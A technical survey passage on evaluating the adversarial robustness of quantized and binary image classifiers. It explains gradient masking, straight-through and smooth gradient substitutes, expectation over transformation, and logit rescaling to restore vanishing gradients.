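The same caution applies to a broader conclusion in *David and Goliath*, that images lie farther from the decision boundary as precision falls, so 8-bit models are generally more robust than 16-bit and 32-bit ones. The paper bases this on attacks that produced larger distortions on low-precision models without lowering accuracy further. However, it also presents evidence that quantization makes the loss harder to optimize, and an attack that optimizes the loss poorly would produce larger distortions even if the boundary had not moved.

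### The straight-through estimator

The STE keeps the real rounding in the forward pass and changes only the derivative. It comes in two versions:

- Unclipped: use Q′(x) = 1 everywhere.
- Clipped: use Q′(x) = 1 inside the clipping range and 0 outside it.

Either takes a line or two of code. In the sketch below, stop(·) marks a quantity that the software treats as a constant when it computes gradients.

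```
unclipped:   y = x + stop(Q(x) − x)

clipped:     c = clamp(x, x_min, x_max)
             y = c + stop(Q(c) − c)
```

In the forward pass, the extra terms cancel and y equals Q(x). In the backward pass, the stopped term has zero gradient, so y has the gradient of x or of the clamp.

In the earlier example of a rounded linear score, the slopes under the STE are again the 1,000 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, so FGSM at ε = 0.03 moves every input value in the right direction and flips the class.

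The clipped STE fails on the same model if the score starts at 1.4. The quantizer's range ends at 1.25, so the clipped STE returns zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The unclipped STE still returns the slopes of the linear score, and at ε = 0.08 it lowers the score by 1.6, to −0.2, which flips the class. QAT code often uses the clipped version, so an evaluator who reuses the training code's backward pass may also get zero gradients outside the range. In a deep network, though, the unclipped version can send the attack in a useless direction, because it also passes gradients through activations so far outside the range that no change within the budget could bring them back. An evaluator can try both versions with one extra run.

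How wrong can the STE be? If a value inside the range moves by d, the STE predicts that the rounded value also moves by d. Rounding changes the start and end points by at most half a step each, so the prediction is off by at most one step s:

| Q(x + d) − Q(x) − d | ≤ s.

That error is small when d spans many steps and large when d is less than a step. With the range of 1.75 used earlier, a change of 0.1 in an activation spans about 15 steps at eight bits but only a sixth of a step at two bits.

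A one-dimensional loss shows what can happen within a step. Let the loss be

J(x) = Q(x) − 0.5x,

with a step of 0.25. One path from x to the loss goes through a quantizer and the other bypasses it, as in a network with a floating-point shortcut. At x = 0.30 the quantizer returns 0.25, so the loss is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. The STE gives a slope of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the attack moves x up.

| Budget ε | Loss after moving up by ε | Loss after moving down by ε | STE direction |
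|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.125 | wrong |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | right |

The quantizer's next jump is at 0.375. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker cannot reach it, so increasing the input only increases the amount that the second path subtracts. A budget of 0.10 is enough to reach the jump, which raises the rounded value from 0.25 to 0.50. The true slope, −0.5, favors decreasing the input, which is right for the smaller budget but wrong for the larger one. The exact derivative is therefore no more reliable than the approximate one, because it describes an infinitesimal change and the attacker can make a larger one.

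The example also shows why a falling loss does not mean that an STE attack has failed. If PGD starts at 0.30 with a budget of 0.10 and steps of 0.02, the loss goes from 0.10 to 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, then jumps to 0.31 and ends at 0.30. An attack that stopped when the loss first fell would miss the jump, and one that returned only the last point would miss the point with the highest loss.

### Approximating only the backward pass

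Athalye and colleagues generalized the STE into backward pass differentiable approximation. Suppose a layer f has no useful derivative. The attacker chooses a differentiable function g that is close to f, runs f in the forward pass, and differentiates g in the backward pass:

- forward: y = f(x)
- backward: ∂J/∂x ≈ ∂J/∂y · g′(x)

The STE is the special case g(x) = x. For a quantized network, PGD with this method looks like this:

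```
x′ = x + a random change within the budget
repeat:
    run the quantized model on x′ with the real rounding
    compute the gradient, using g′ at every quantizer
    x′ = Π( x′ + α · sign(gradient) )
    if the quantized model misclassifies x′, stop: x is broken
```

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than on a smooth network. Athalye and colleagues ran each of their attacks until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

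Keeping the real rounding in the forward pass matters because using g in both passes means attacking a smooth copy of the network. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. The first defence was thermometer encoding, the coarse input quantization mentioned at the start of this section. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes in a pixel usually leave the row unchanged, so the encoding blocks gradients just as rounding does. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 1% at ε = 0.015, about half the perturbation budget at which the designers had measured 50% accuracy.

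When the designers added adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031. The new attack lowered this to 30%, whereas an adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the result to training on images from the designers' own, weaker attack, which didn't prepare the network for a stronger one. Engineers who combine adversarial training with QAT run the same risk if the attack in their training loop has a poor gradient.

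Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, including thermometer encoding. Seven of them depended on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows directly from how the defence works. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients, and quantized networks can have all three.

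| Kind of obfuscated gradient | General cause | Possible cause in a quantized network | Remedy in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered: missing or incorrect | A non-differentiable operation or numerical instability | Rounding of inputs or activations | Backward pass approximation |
| Stochastic: different on every run | Randomness at test time | Random rounding or a random bit-width | Averaging gradients over many draws |
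| Vanishing or exploding: too small or too large to use | A very deep computation, such as a loop that repeatedly runs a network | Very large outputs, as in some binary networks | A change of variables that avoids the deep computation |

Engineers usually quantize a network to save memory, but the attack fails in the same way as it does on a network designed to hide its gradients. A network can also have several of these problems at once, and then fixing only the rounding leaves the attack weak.

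### Smoother substitutes

Backward pass approximation leaves the choice of g open, and the identity ignores the staircase entirely. A closer match replaces each jump with a smooth rise. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, define such a function. In the notation used here, it is

Q_T(x) = v₀ + s · [ Φ((x − θ₁)/T) + … + Φ((x − θ_L)/T) ],

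where v₀ is the lowest allowed value, θ₁ to θ_L are the thresholds at which Q jumps, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The number T sets how wide each rise is. As T shrinks to zero, Q_T turns into the staircase.

Q_T(x) is also the average of Q(x + noise) when the noise is normal with standard deviation T, because each Φ is the probability that the noisy value lies above that threshold. Its slope therefore describes the trend of the staircase over a neighbourhood about as wide as T. For the loss Q(x) − 0.5x at x = 0.30, different widths give different directions:

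| Width T | Slope of Q_T | Slope of the loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.15 | −0.35 | down |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | +0.15 | up |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | +0.50 | up |

At a width of half a step, the substitute is nearly the same as the STE. At a width of 0.03, the jump at 0.375 barely affects it, and it gives the right direction for a budget of 0.05. A sensible width is therefore roughly the distance an activation can move under attack. An evaluator can estimate this distance by comparing each layer's activations on clean and attacked images, and then try a few widths around it.

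Making the substitute match the quantizer as closely as possible is a mistake. At T = 0.01 the slope is about 10 at a threshold but practically zero at x = 0.30, so the attack again gets almost no gradient there. *StableQAT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a popular substitute built from tanh curves. As the curves sharpen towards the staircase, the slope still averages 1 but its variance grows without limit.

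Their own substitute keeps the slope bounded. Measure x in steps, so that r = x/s, and let r̂ be the nearest integer. In its simplest form, the slope is

g = (1 − a · cos(π(r + r̂))) / (1 + a · cos(π(r + r̂))),

where a is between 0 and 1. Setting a = 0 gives the STE. Their default corresponds to a of about 0.93, which makes the slope about 0.03 in the middle of a stair and 1 at its edges. At x = 0.30 in the example it is 0.14, so the loss has a slope of −0.36 and the attack moves down, against the STE.

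Chen and colleagues developed this function to train networks at two to four bits, where they attribute biased and unstable updates to the mismatch between the STE and real rounding. They report more stable training and better results than with the STE for language and image models. Song and colleagues also list gradient mismatch as an added obstacle when QAT rounds activations to very few bits. Ichikawa and colleagues analysed STE training mathematically for a linear model with rounded weights and inputs. The model's error typically plateaus and then drops sharply, and at low bit-widths progress becomes uneven and slower. The analysis does not establish that attacks on inputs behave similarly, but if they do, an evaluator who stops at the first plateau would stop too early.

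### Why training results do not settle the choice for attacks

The earlier *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) proved that, at small learning rates, a large class of substitutes trains a network's weights almost exactly as the STE does. This seems to make the search for better substitutes pointless. The match requires adjusting the learning rate and initial weights with plain gradient descent, but not with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update by the size of past gradients. Experiments with 2-bit weights on a small digit classifier and on ResNet50 confirmed the result.

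The proof relies on the fact that a weight affects a rounded network only when it crosses a threshold. Between thresholds, a substitute multiplies the weight's updates by a positive number, which changes the weight's speed but not its direction. Suppose the substitute has slope g(w) at weight w. Schoenbauer and colleagues stretch the positions within each interval by the map

M(w) = w_b + α · ∫ dv / g(v), integrated from w_b to w,

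where w_b is a threshold and α is chosen so that each interval keeps its length. Where g is small and the weight moves slowly, the map stretches the distance to match. A weight trained with the substitute and a second weight trained with the STE from the mapped position then cross the thresholds at nearly the same time. The mismatch that each step adds on its own is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

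This contradicts Chen and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because with plain gradient descent the bound on the mismatch also grows with the square of the ratio between the substitute's largest and smallest slopes. That ratio is about 29 for their default, so the guarantee is weak unless the learning rate is very small.

We can conclude little about attacks from this result, and Schoenbauer and colleagues state that they do not address activation quantizers. Each weight has its own quantizer, so the substitute scales the weight's whole gradient by one positive factor. An input value typically affects the loss along many paths through different quantizers, and its gradient is the sum over those paths. A substitute scales each path's contribution by a different factor, which can change the sign of the sum. In the example, the unrounded path contributes −0.5, while the rounded path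 contributes 1 with the STE and 0.14 with Chen and colleagues' function. An attacker also cannot shift the starting image to compensate for a change of substitute, and PGD's steps are often large relative to the perturbation budget.

No published result identifies the best substitute for attacks, so the practical course is to try several. An evaluator can attack the unrounded copy, then use the clipped STE, the unclipped STE and one or two smoother functions. Every resulting image is tested on the quantized model, and an input counts as broken if the model misclassifies any of its images. The full-precision control has no quantizers, so these attacks are all identical on it. It should get the same number of PGD runs, each from a different random start, to keep the effort equal.

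### Random quantizers

Some quantizers are random. Stochastic rounding, for example, sends a value to one of its two neighbours, with the nearer one more likely. With a step of 0.25, it rounds 0.30 to 0.25 four times in five and to 0.50 one time in five, so the average is exactly 0.30. In the one-dimensional example, the average loss becomes x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and the STE gives the right direction for this average loss at every budget within the range. In a deep network, the later layers are not linear, so the STE is again only an approximation.

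A single draw of the rounding can still give a misleading gradient. The remedy is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker follows the average gradient over k random draws:

∇ E[J(x, r)] = E[∇J(x, r)] ≈ (1/k) · [ ∇J(x, r₁) + … + ∇J(x, r_k) ].

Here r stands for all the random choices in one run of the model. Where real rounding blocks the gradient, each term also needs a substitute gradient.

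```
at each attack step:
    G = 0
    repeat k times:
        draw new random choices r
        G = G + gradient of J(x′, r), using g′ at every quantizer
    x′ = Π( x′ + α · sign(G) )
```

The random error in G/k is proportional to 1/√k, so quadrupling the number of draws halves it. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough against a defence that randomly sets activations to zero, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step.

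The draws should be new at every step. Another defence in the same study randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of resizings and measured 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. Their own attack, over the full range of resizings, reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

A randomized model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so attacks on it need a scoring rule. The strictest rule used by Athalye and colleagues counts an attack as successful only if the model is wrong on all ten runs. Mean accuracy over many runs is easier to compare with a deterministic control. With either rule, the test runs should use new random draws, or the score will overstate the success of an attack that happened to fit the draws used to create it.

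Attacks on randomized defences do not always need averaging. In 2022, Papernot and co-authors showed that most defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. Defences are harder to attack when they combine randomness with operations that have no derivative, as random rounding does. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns that approximating the gradients of such operations can produce a weak attack and a misleading evaluation.

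### A binary network with random weights

Galloway and colleagues tested a random quantizer as a defence. In one layer of their binary neural network for classifying digits, each weight became +1 or −1 at random on every run, with probabilities that depended on its underlying real value. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a change to the input that has a small L2 norm and makes the model choose a wrong class.

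After 100 iterations, the narrowest random network still had 71% accuracy, while almost every full-precision network was at zero. After 1,000 iterations, the random network had 38% accuracy, compared with 19% for binary networks without the randomness. Galloway and colleagues explain that the network is different at every step of an iterative attack, so the attack makes little progress in any one direction.

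That explanation describes a problem with the attack that averaging gradients is meant to solve. Accuracy was also still falling between 100 and 1,000 iterations. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so the remaining 38% measures how often the search failed, not how many images were safe within some distance. Galloway and colleagues considered the longer attack a substantial effort because it took about a hundred times as long as training the networks, but extra iterations on single draws are a poor substitute for a stable gradient.

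Their transfer tests support the same conclusion. After adversarial training, the random networks kept 56% to 78% accuracy, depending on their width, on images crafted on a substitute network. Binary networks with a scaling constant and no randomness kept 95% to 96%. The random networks were more accurate only when the attack depended on their own shifting gradients.

### Random precision and mixed-precision ensembles

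*Double-Win Quant* randomizes the bit-width instead of the individual weights. The network switches between precisions at random during both training and inference, so an attacker does not know which version will classify an image. The defence relies on attacks transferring poorly between precisions. Poor transfer could mean that few perturbations fool all the versions, or only that an attack on one version is not designed to find them.

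An attack on all the versions can help tell these apart. When there are only a few possible precisions, the attacker can compute the gradient at each one and take the exact average instead of sampling. If this attack lowers accuracy much further than an attack on one randomly chosen precision, part of the apparent robustness was due to the single-precision attack ignoring the other versions.

A mixed-precision ensemble runs versions of a network at different precisions on every image and combines their answers. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) uses a vote between one full-precision network and two low-precision networks. It was designed to combine the clean accuracy of the full-precision network with the robustness that earlier studies had reported for low-precision ones. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble kept 26.8% accuracy averaged over four attacks, compared with 11.6% for a single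 full-precision network.

Most of that gain came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, under which accuracy rose from 13.4% to 48.5%. Under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, the single network scored 10.7% and the ensemble 13.6%. Even 10.7% looks high for a network without adversarial training. In Li and colleagues' comparison of training pipelines, the accuracy of such networks fell to about zero at less than a third of that ε, although with a different architecture. The PGD attack may have been weak on both models.

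A vote has no gradient, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of only the networks that voted for the winning class. This can make the attack's progress unstable. Once the attack changes one network's prediction, that network drops out of the average, and later steps may change the prediction back.

In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry attacked the same defence with a simpler loss. They averaged the class probabilities of all three networks, regardless of how each voted, and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, less than a third of the original perturbation budget. The defence's code already had an approximate backward pass through the rounding, but a gradient through each quantizer was not enough. The original attack also needed a loss that included all three networks, and more steps.

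## Vanishing gradients in binary networks with large outputs

A gradient attack can fail even on a network with no quantizer between the input and the loss. Gupta and Ajanthan trained a ResNet-18 with all-binary weights and floating-point activations. PGD reduced the full-precision version to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but left the binary-weight one at 26.98%. The difference arose in the last step of the calculation, where the loss converts the network's outputs into probabilities. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because software can differentiate such a network exactly.

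### The error signal and the Jacobian

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the largest logit determines the prediction. The usual loss, cross-entropy, first applies the softmax function, which turns the logits z₁ to z_d into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_d)).

The loss J is then −log p for the correct class. Its slope with respect to logit i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where the label yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to input value xₖ is

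∂J/∂xₖ = (p₁ − y₁) · ∂z₁/∂xₖ + … + (p_d − y_d) · ∂z_d/∂xₖ.

An attack needs both the error signal, made up of the differences pᵢ − yᵢ, and the Jacobian, whose entries ∂zᵢ/∂xₖ describe how each input value affects each logit. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p is almost equal to y, so the error signal is almost zero however strongly the input affects the logits.

Suppose a ten-class network's logit for the correct class exceeds each of the other nine logits, which are equal, by a margin m. The derivative of the softmax cross-entropy loss is then −9e⁻ᵐ / (1 + 9e⁻ᵐ) with respect to the correct logit and e⁻ᵐ / (1 + 9e⁻ᵐ) with respect to each of the others.

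| Margin | Correct-class term, exact | Correct-class term, 32-bit | Each rival's term, 32-bit | Correct-class term after dividing the logits by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | −4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.77 |
| 40 | −3.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.14 |
| 120 | −6.9 × 10⁻⁵² | 0 | 0 | −5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

At a margin of 10, the gradient is small but usable for FGSM and PGD under an L∞ budget, because they use only its sign. An L2 attack that uses the raw gradient would already take very short steps.

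At a margin of 120, every term of the gradient is zero, because e⁻¹²⁰ is far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can represent, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. FGSM therefore returns the image unchanged.

At a margin of 40, the attack fails in a way that an evaluator who only checks for zero gradients would miss. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the computer rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1 and its term in the gradient to 0. The rivals' terms remain nonzero, so the attack still raises the rivals' logits but ignores what happens to the correct one. For example, if increasing an input value by one unit would raise every rival's logit by 1 and the correct logit by 2, the attack should decrease that value. But the computed slope is positive, so the attack increases the value and widens the margin.

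In this example, the correct-class term becomes zero at a margin of about 19. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raises that limit only to about 39, so the term is still zero at a margin of 40.

Dividing the logits by a positive constant restores the error signal without changing any prediction, because the largest logit stays the largest. Dividing by 10 reduces the margin of 120 to 12, which makes the error signal large enough to use again. The attacker uses the divided logits only to compute the gradient and tests the resulting image on the original network.

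Full-precision networks can have the same problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. For a full-precision ResNet-20, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubble images tested, and the network's average confidence in the right answer was 1.0 to four decimal places.

### Why binary networks produce large logits

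Trained full-precision weights are typically small fractions, whereas binary weights are all −1 or +1. If the last layer is binary too, each logit is a sum of hundreds of activations that the weights don't scale down. Galloway and colleagues measured logits about four times as large in a binary digit classifier as in the full-precision version or in a binary version with a small learned scaling constant. This increase turns a margin of 10 into 40, which makes a large difference once the logits are exponentiated.

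They compared this with defensive distillation, an earlier defence that also made logits too large for the softmax. Its designers trained a network with the logits divided by a large constant, called the temperature, and removed the constant when they deployed the network. FGSM then failed more often, but an attacker could defeat the defence by guessing the temperature or by transferring images from another network.

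The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits under FGSM at ε = 0.3, first when Galloway and colleagues attacked each network directly and then when they transferred adversarial images from a substitute network.

| Filters in first layer | Full precision | Binary, unscaled | Binary, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22% / 79% | 59% / 46% | 15% / 51% |
| 128 | 18% / 78% | 70% / 55% | 11% / 56% |
| 256 | 17% / 73% | 78% / 39% | 16% / 54% |

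A direct attack has more information than a transferred one, so it should do more damage. It did for the full-precision and scaled binary networks at every width. For the unscaled binary network, the transferred images did more damage at every width, and the gap was largest for the widest network. This fits the explanation based on large outputs, since a wider layer sums more terms.

Results from adversarial training also suggest that the unscaled binary network's 78% accuracy under direct FGSM was inflated. When Galloway and colleagues trained the widest networks on FGSM images for the last five epochs, accuracy under this attack rose from 17% to 70% for the full-precision network but fell from 78% to 58% for the unscaled binary one. They attribute this to binary weights that rarely change sign late in training. That could explain a lack of improvement, but probably not a drop of 20 points.

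Large logits were probably not the only obstacle to attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack compares logits directly, without a softmax, yet the unscaled binary networks kept between 7% and 22% accuracy after 100 iterations, which were enough to break almost every full-precision network. The wider binary networks did better. Galloway and colleagues suspected a second kind of masking, caused by gradients that change abruptly between points. To illustrate it, they trained tiny networks to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With a binary hidden layer, the slope of the output had sharp edges and peaks. When they doubled the number of hidden units, the slope almost disappeared. Rescaling the logits cannot fix such gradients, because the problem is in the Jacobian.

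### Choosing a scale for the attack

Galloway and colleagues put their scaling constant inside the network and trained with it, which produces a different model. An evaluator usually must test a model someone else has already trained. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore left the network unchanged and rescaled only the logits that the attack uses.

They first checked whether the gradients were misleading PGD. Their attack used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a step size of 2 and 20 iterations. Three results suggested that it was failing:

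- Twenty random starts instead of one lowered the accuracy of the binary-weight ResNet-18 only from 26.98% to 17.91%.
- Extra iterations did not help, and no step size brought the binary networks to zero.
- Images transferred from the full-precision network fooled the binary ones more often than direct PGD did.

A fourth check, increasing the budget, showed nothing unusual. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to PGD's random start, which changes the image more when the budget is larger, even if the gradient is useless.

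From these checks they concluded that the gradients were vanishing or exploding. They ruled out non-differentiable operations as the cause because binary networks can be trained from scratch. That argument is sound for binary weights but weaker for binary activations, because training then depends on the STE and an attack may need a better approximation than training does.

Their remedy is to multiply the logits by a positive number β before the softmax:

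```
repeat:
    z = logits of the network at x′
    loss = cross-entropy of softmax(β · z)
    x′ = Π( x′ + α · sign(gradient of loss) )
test x′ on the original network
```

The gradient becomes β times the error signal times the Jacobian, and the error signal also depends on β. A large β saturates the softmax. A β close to zero gives the largest error signal but shrinks the scaled Jacobian towards zero. The best value lies in between, and Gupta and Ajanthan offer two ways to find it.

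Network Jacobian scaling starts from the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how much the network stretches small input changes in different directions. It sets β to one over their mean, estimated from 100 test images, so that the scaled network neither stretches nor shrinks changes on average. In the full-precision ResNet-18 the mean was 8.1, and in the binary-weight one it was 35.3, which gives a β of about 0.03. A second step makes sure that the softmax leaves at least a share ρ of the probability to the wrong classes. For d classes and a gap γ between the largest and smallest logits, it requires

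β < −log( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ.

With ten classes and the default ρ = 0.01, the upper limit on β is about 6.8/γ, or 0.057 in the example with a margin of 120.

Hessian norm scaling has no such setting to choose. For each image, it tries 100 values of β and keeps the one that maximizes the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. If the Hessian is large, a tiny change in the input changes the gradient noticeably, so information is getting through the network in both directions. In a network with ReLU activations, the logits are linear around almost every point and the Hessian simplifies to

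β² · Mᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) M,

where M is the Jacobian and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The factor β² rules out values near zero. The bracket is zero when one class has all the probability, which rules out values that saturate the softmax. With only two classes, the maximum occurs where the scaled margin is about 2.4.

Both methods are cheap. One FGSM image took 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with Jacobian scaling and 0.093 with Hessian scaling.

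The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the lower score of the two scaling methods in each case.

| Network | FGSM | Scaled FGSM | PGD | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 7.62% | 5.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 40.49% | 2.51% | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, fully binary | 40.84% | 19.09% | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 11.01% | 9.66% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
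| VGG-16, binary weights | 57.55% | 3.43% | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, fully binary | 79.92% | 15.39% | 78.01% | 0.01% |

The error was large for the fully binary VGG-16. Standard PGD suggested that the network withstood most attacks, but scaling its outputs by a single factor reduced its accuracy under attack by 78 points. Under an L2 budget, its accuracy fell similarly, from 85.62% to 0.49%. The two scaling methods usually gave close results, although on CIFAR-100 the binary-weight ResNet-18 kept 2.45% accuracy with Jacobian scaling and 0.00% with Hessian scaling.

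These scores show that the apparent advantage of the binary networks was false. Nearly all the scores are zero, so they cannot be used to rank the networks. A ranking would need a smaller budget, at which the networks still classify some images correctly.

Gupta and Ajanthan also measured how much of the gradient was missing. A signed gradient with 3,072 nonzero entries has a length of about 55. For the binary-weight ResNet-18, the average length was 44, which would fit about one image in five having no gradient at all. For the fully binary ResNet-18, the average was already at its maximum before scaling, yet scaling still lowered the PGD score from 8.57% to 0.03%. Its gradient was therefore nonzero but pointed in a poor direction. This could happen if only the correct-class term vanished, as it does at a margin of 40 in the example, but they did not test for it.

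### A loss that ignores the scale

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids choosing a scale. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* defines it as

DLR = −(z_correct − z_rival) / (z_first − z_third),

where z_rival is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the three largest logits are 120, 80 and 40 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −40/80 = −0.5. Dividing them by 10 gives −4/8, which is the same. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either. The slopes with respect to the three logits are about −0.006, 0.013 and −0.006, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily. With cross-entropy, the correct-class term for these logits would round to zero.

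The loss becomes positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Its formula needs at least three classes. The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* have only two, so the paper used a modified version to overcome their zero gradients.

On some binary networks, PGD with the DLR loss was as strong as Gupta and Ajanthan's scaled attacks. Both reduced their binary-weight ResNet-18 to 0.00% accuracy. On the fully binary ResNet-18, however, PGD with DLR left 4.57% accuracy, compared with 0.03% for scaled cross-entropy. On the binary-weight VGG-16, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size left 8.23% with DLR, while scaled PGD left 0%. DLR also weakened the single-step FGSM attack on the full-precision ResNet-18, which left 19.48% accuracy with DLR and 7.62% with plain cross-entropy. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR everywhere would therefore strengthen some attacks and weaken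 others.

One reason may be that DLR uses only a few logits, whereas cross-entropy uses all of them. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits. They divide the logits by the gap between the top two, then multiply them by a factor chosen to maximize the useful part of the gradient relative to rounding error. In the example with nine equal rivals, this gives a scaled margin of about 2.1, so a margin of 120 is divided by about 57.

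They also recompute the scale at every attack step, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan set it once, before the attack changes the image. The margin shrinks as the attack succeeds, so a scale that suited a margin of 120 becomes far too small for a margin of 2.

Yu and colleagues tested only full-precision networks. For one CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR and 40.12% with their loss. Most of the other networks had been trained adversarially and did not have severely saturated outputs. For these networks, the corrected scale typically lowered accuracy under attack by about two or three percentage points on CIFAR-10.

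*Attacking Bayes* (2024) made a similar correction for Bayesian networks, whose weights are random. It divided the logits by 100, and its attack then reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to nearly 0%. It also had to fix a bug in the original evaluation, which had applied the softmax twice. That mistake is easy to make when a model outputs probabilities but the loss function expects logits. Another option is the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which uses gradients of the differences between logits, so rescaling the network does not affect it.

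### Where rescaling helps little or does harm

Rescaling can only repair a saturated error signal. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in their binary networks for ImageNet, where standard FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. Like most binary networks for ImageNet, these kept their first and last layers in floating point and had scaling factors in each layer, because full binarization reduces accuracy too much on that dataset. The CIFAR networks in which they did find masking had every layer binarized. The masking therefore depends on the network's design, and the number of bits alone does not predict it.

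*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a broader benchmark, supports this. It tested seven methods of binarizing a ResNet-18, most of which use scaling factors. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision network kept 7.87% of its clean accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03, while no binary network kept more than 4.64%. Standard PGD thus made these binary networks look less robust than the full-precision one, whereas it had made Gupta and Ajanthan's look more robust.

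On ImageNet the order reversed. At a much smaller budget of 0.003, the full-precision network kept 2.46% of its clean accuracy, while the binary networks kept between 5.72% and 26.33%. Zhao and colleagues link the reversal to fewer training images per class and limited network capacity, and reproduced it by varying each factor on a smaller dataset. However, the original binary method, which has no scaling factors, scored highest. The attacks used ordinary cross-entropy without rescaling, so some of that advantage could again be due to gradient masking.

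Rescaling changes little on adversarially trained networks. The table gives PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a full-precision ResNet-18 and three binary-weight versions, each trained with a different method.

| Adversarially trained network | PGD | PGD with β fixed at 0.1 | PGD with the better chosen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.73% | 61.27% | 47.17% |
| Binary weights, BinaryConnect | 41.29% | 54.24% | 39.34% |
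| Binary weights, GD-tanh | 42.77% | 56.78% | 42.14% |
| Binary weights, MD-tanh | 41.34% | 54.22% | 40.67% |

These networks make less confident predictions, so their error signals were already large enough. The binary-weight networks are about 5 to 8 points less robust than the full-precision network under the strongest attack in the table.

Fixing β at 0.1 weakened the attack by 12 to 14 points, probably because a small β spreads the error signal over all the wrong classes. For example, if the highest wrong logit is 2 below the correct one and eight others are 10 below, the highest receives 99.7% of the error signal that goes to wrong classes when β = 1. When β = 0.1, it receives only 22%, and most of the signal goes to raising logits that are unlikely to exceed the correct one.

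In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, the effect of ρ varied between networks. For the binary-weight network with standard training, every ρ tested from 10⁻⁵ to 0.5 reduced accuracy under PGD to zero, while 10⁻¹⁵ left it at 9.61%. For the adversarially trained full-precision network, a ρ of 10⁻⁹ left accuracy at 47.66% and a ρ of 0.5 left it at 57.57%. The best β can also be above 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied logits by 10 to attack a defence that had appeared robust to ordinary PGD.

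No fixed scale is therefore safe for every model. An evaluator can also attack each image with PGD at several values of β above and below 1, and with PGD on the DLR loss. The full-precision control needs the same runs, because its outputs can also be saturated. Scaling lowered the accuracy of Gupta and Ajanthan's full-precision ResNet-50 under PGD from 0.69% to zero.

### Saturation in the hidden layers

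Activation functions can saturate too. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and about 0.0002 at an input of 5. At an input of 10, it is zero in 32-bit arithmetic if the software computes the slope from the rounded output. This saturation degrades the Jacobian, so multiplying the logits by β cannot undo it.

In 2018, Rakin and colleagues reported that quantizing activations after a tanh greatly improved the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with a 2-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network directly with PGD and then with adversarial images generated on a separately trained VGG-16.

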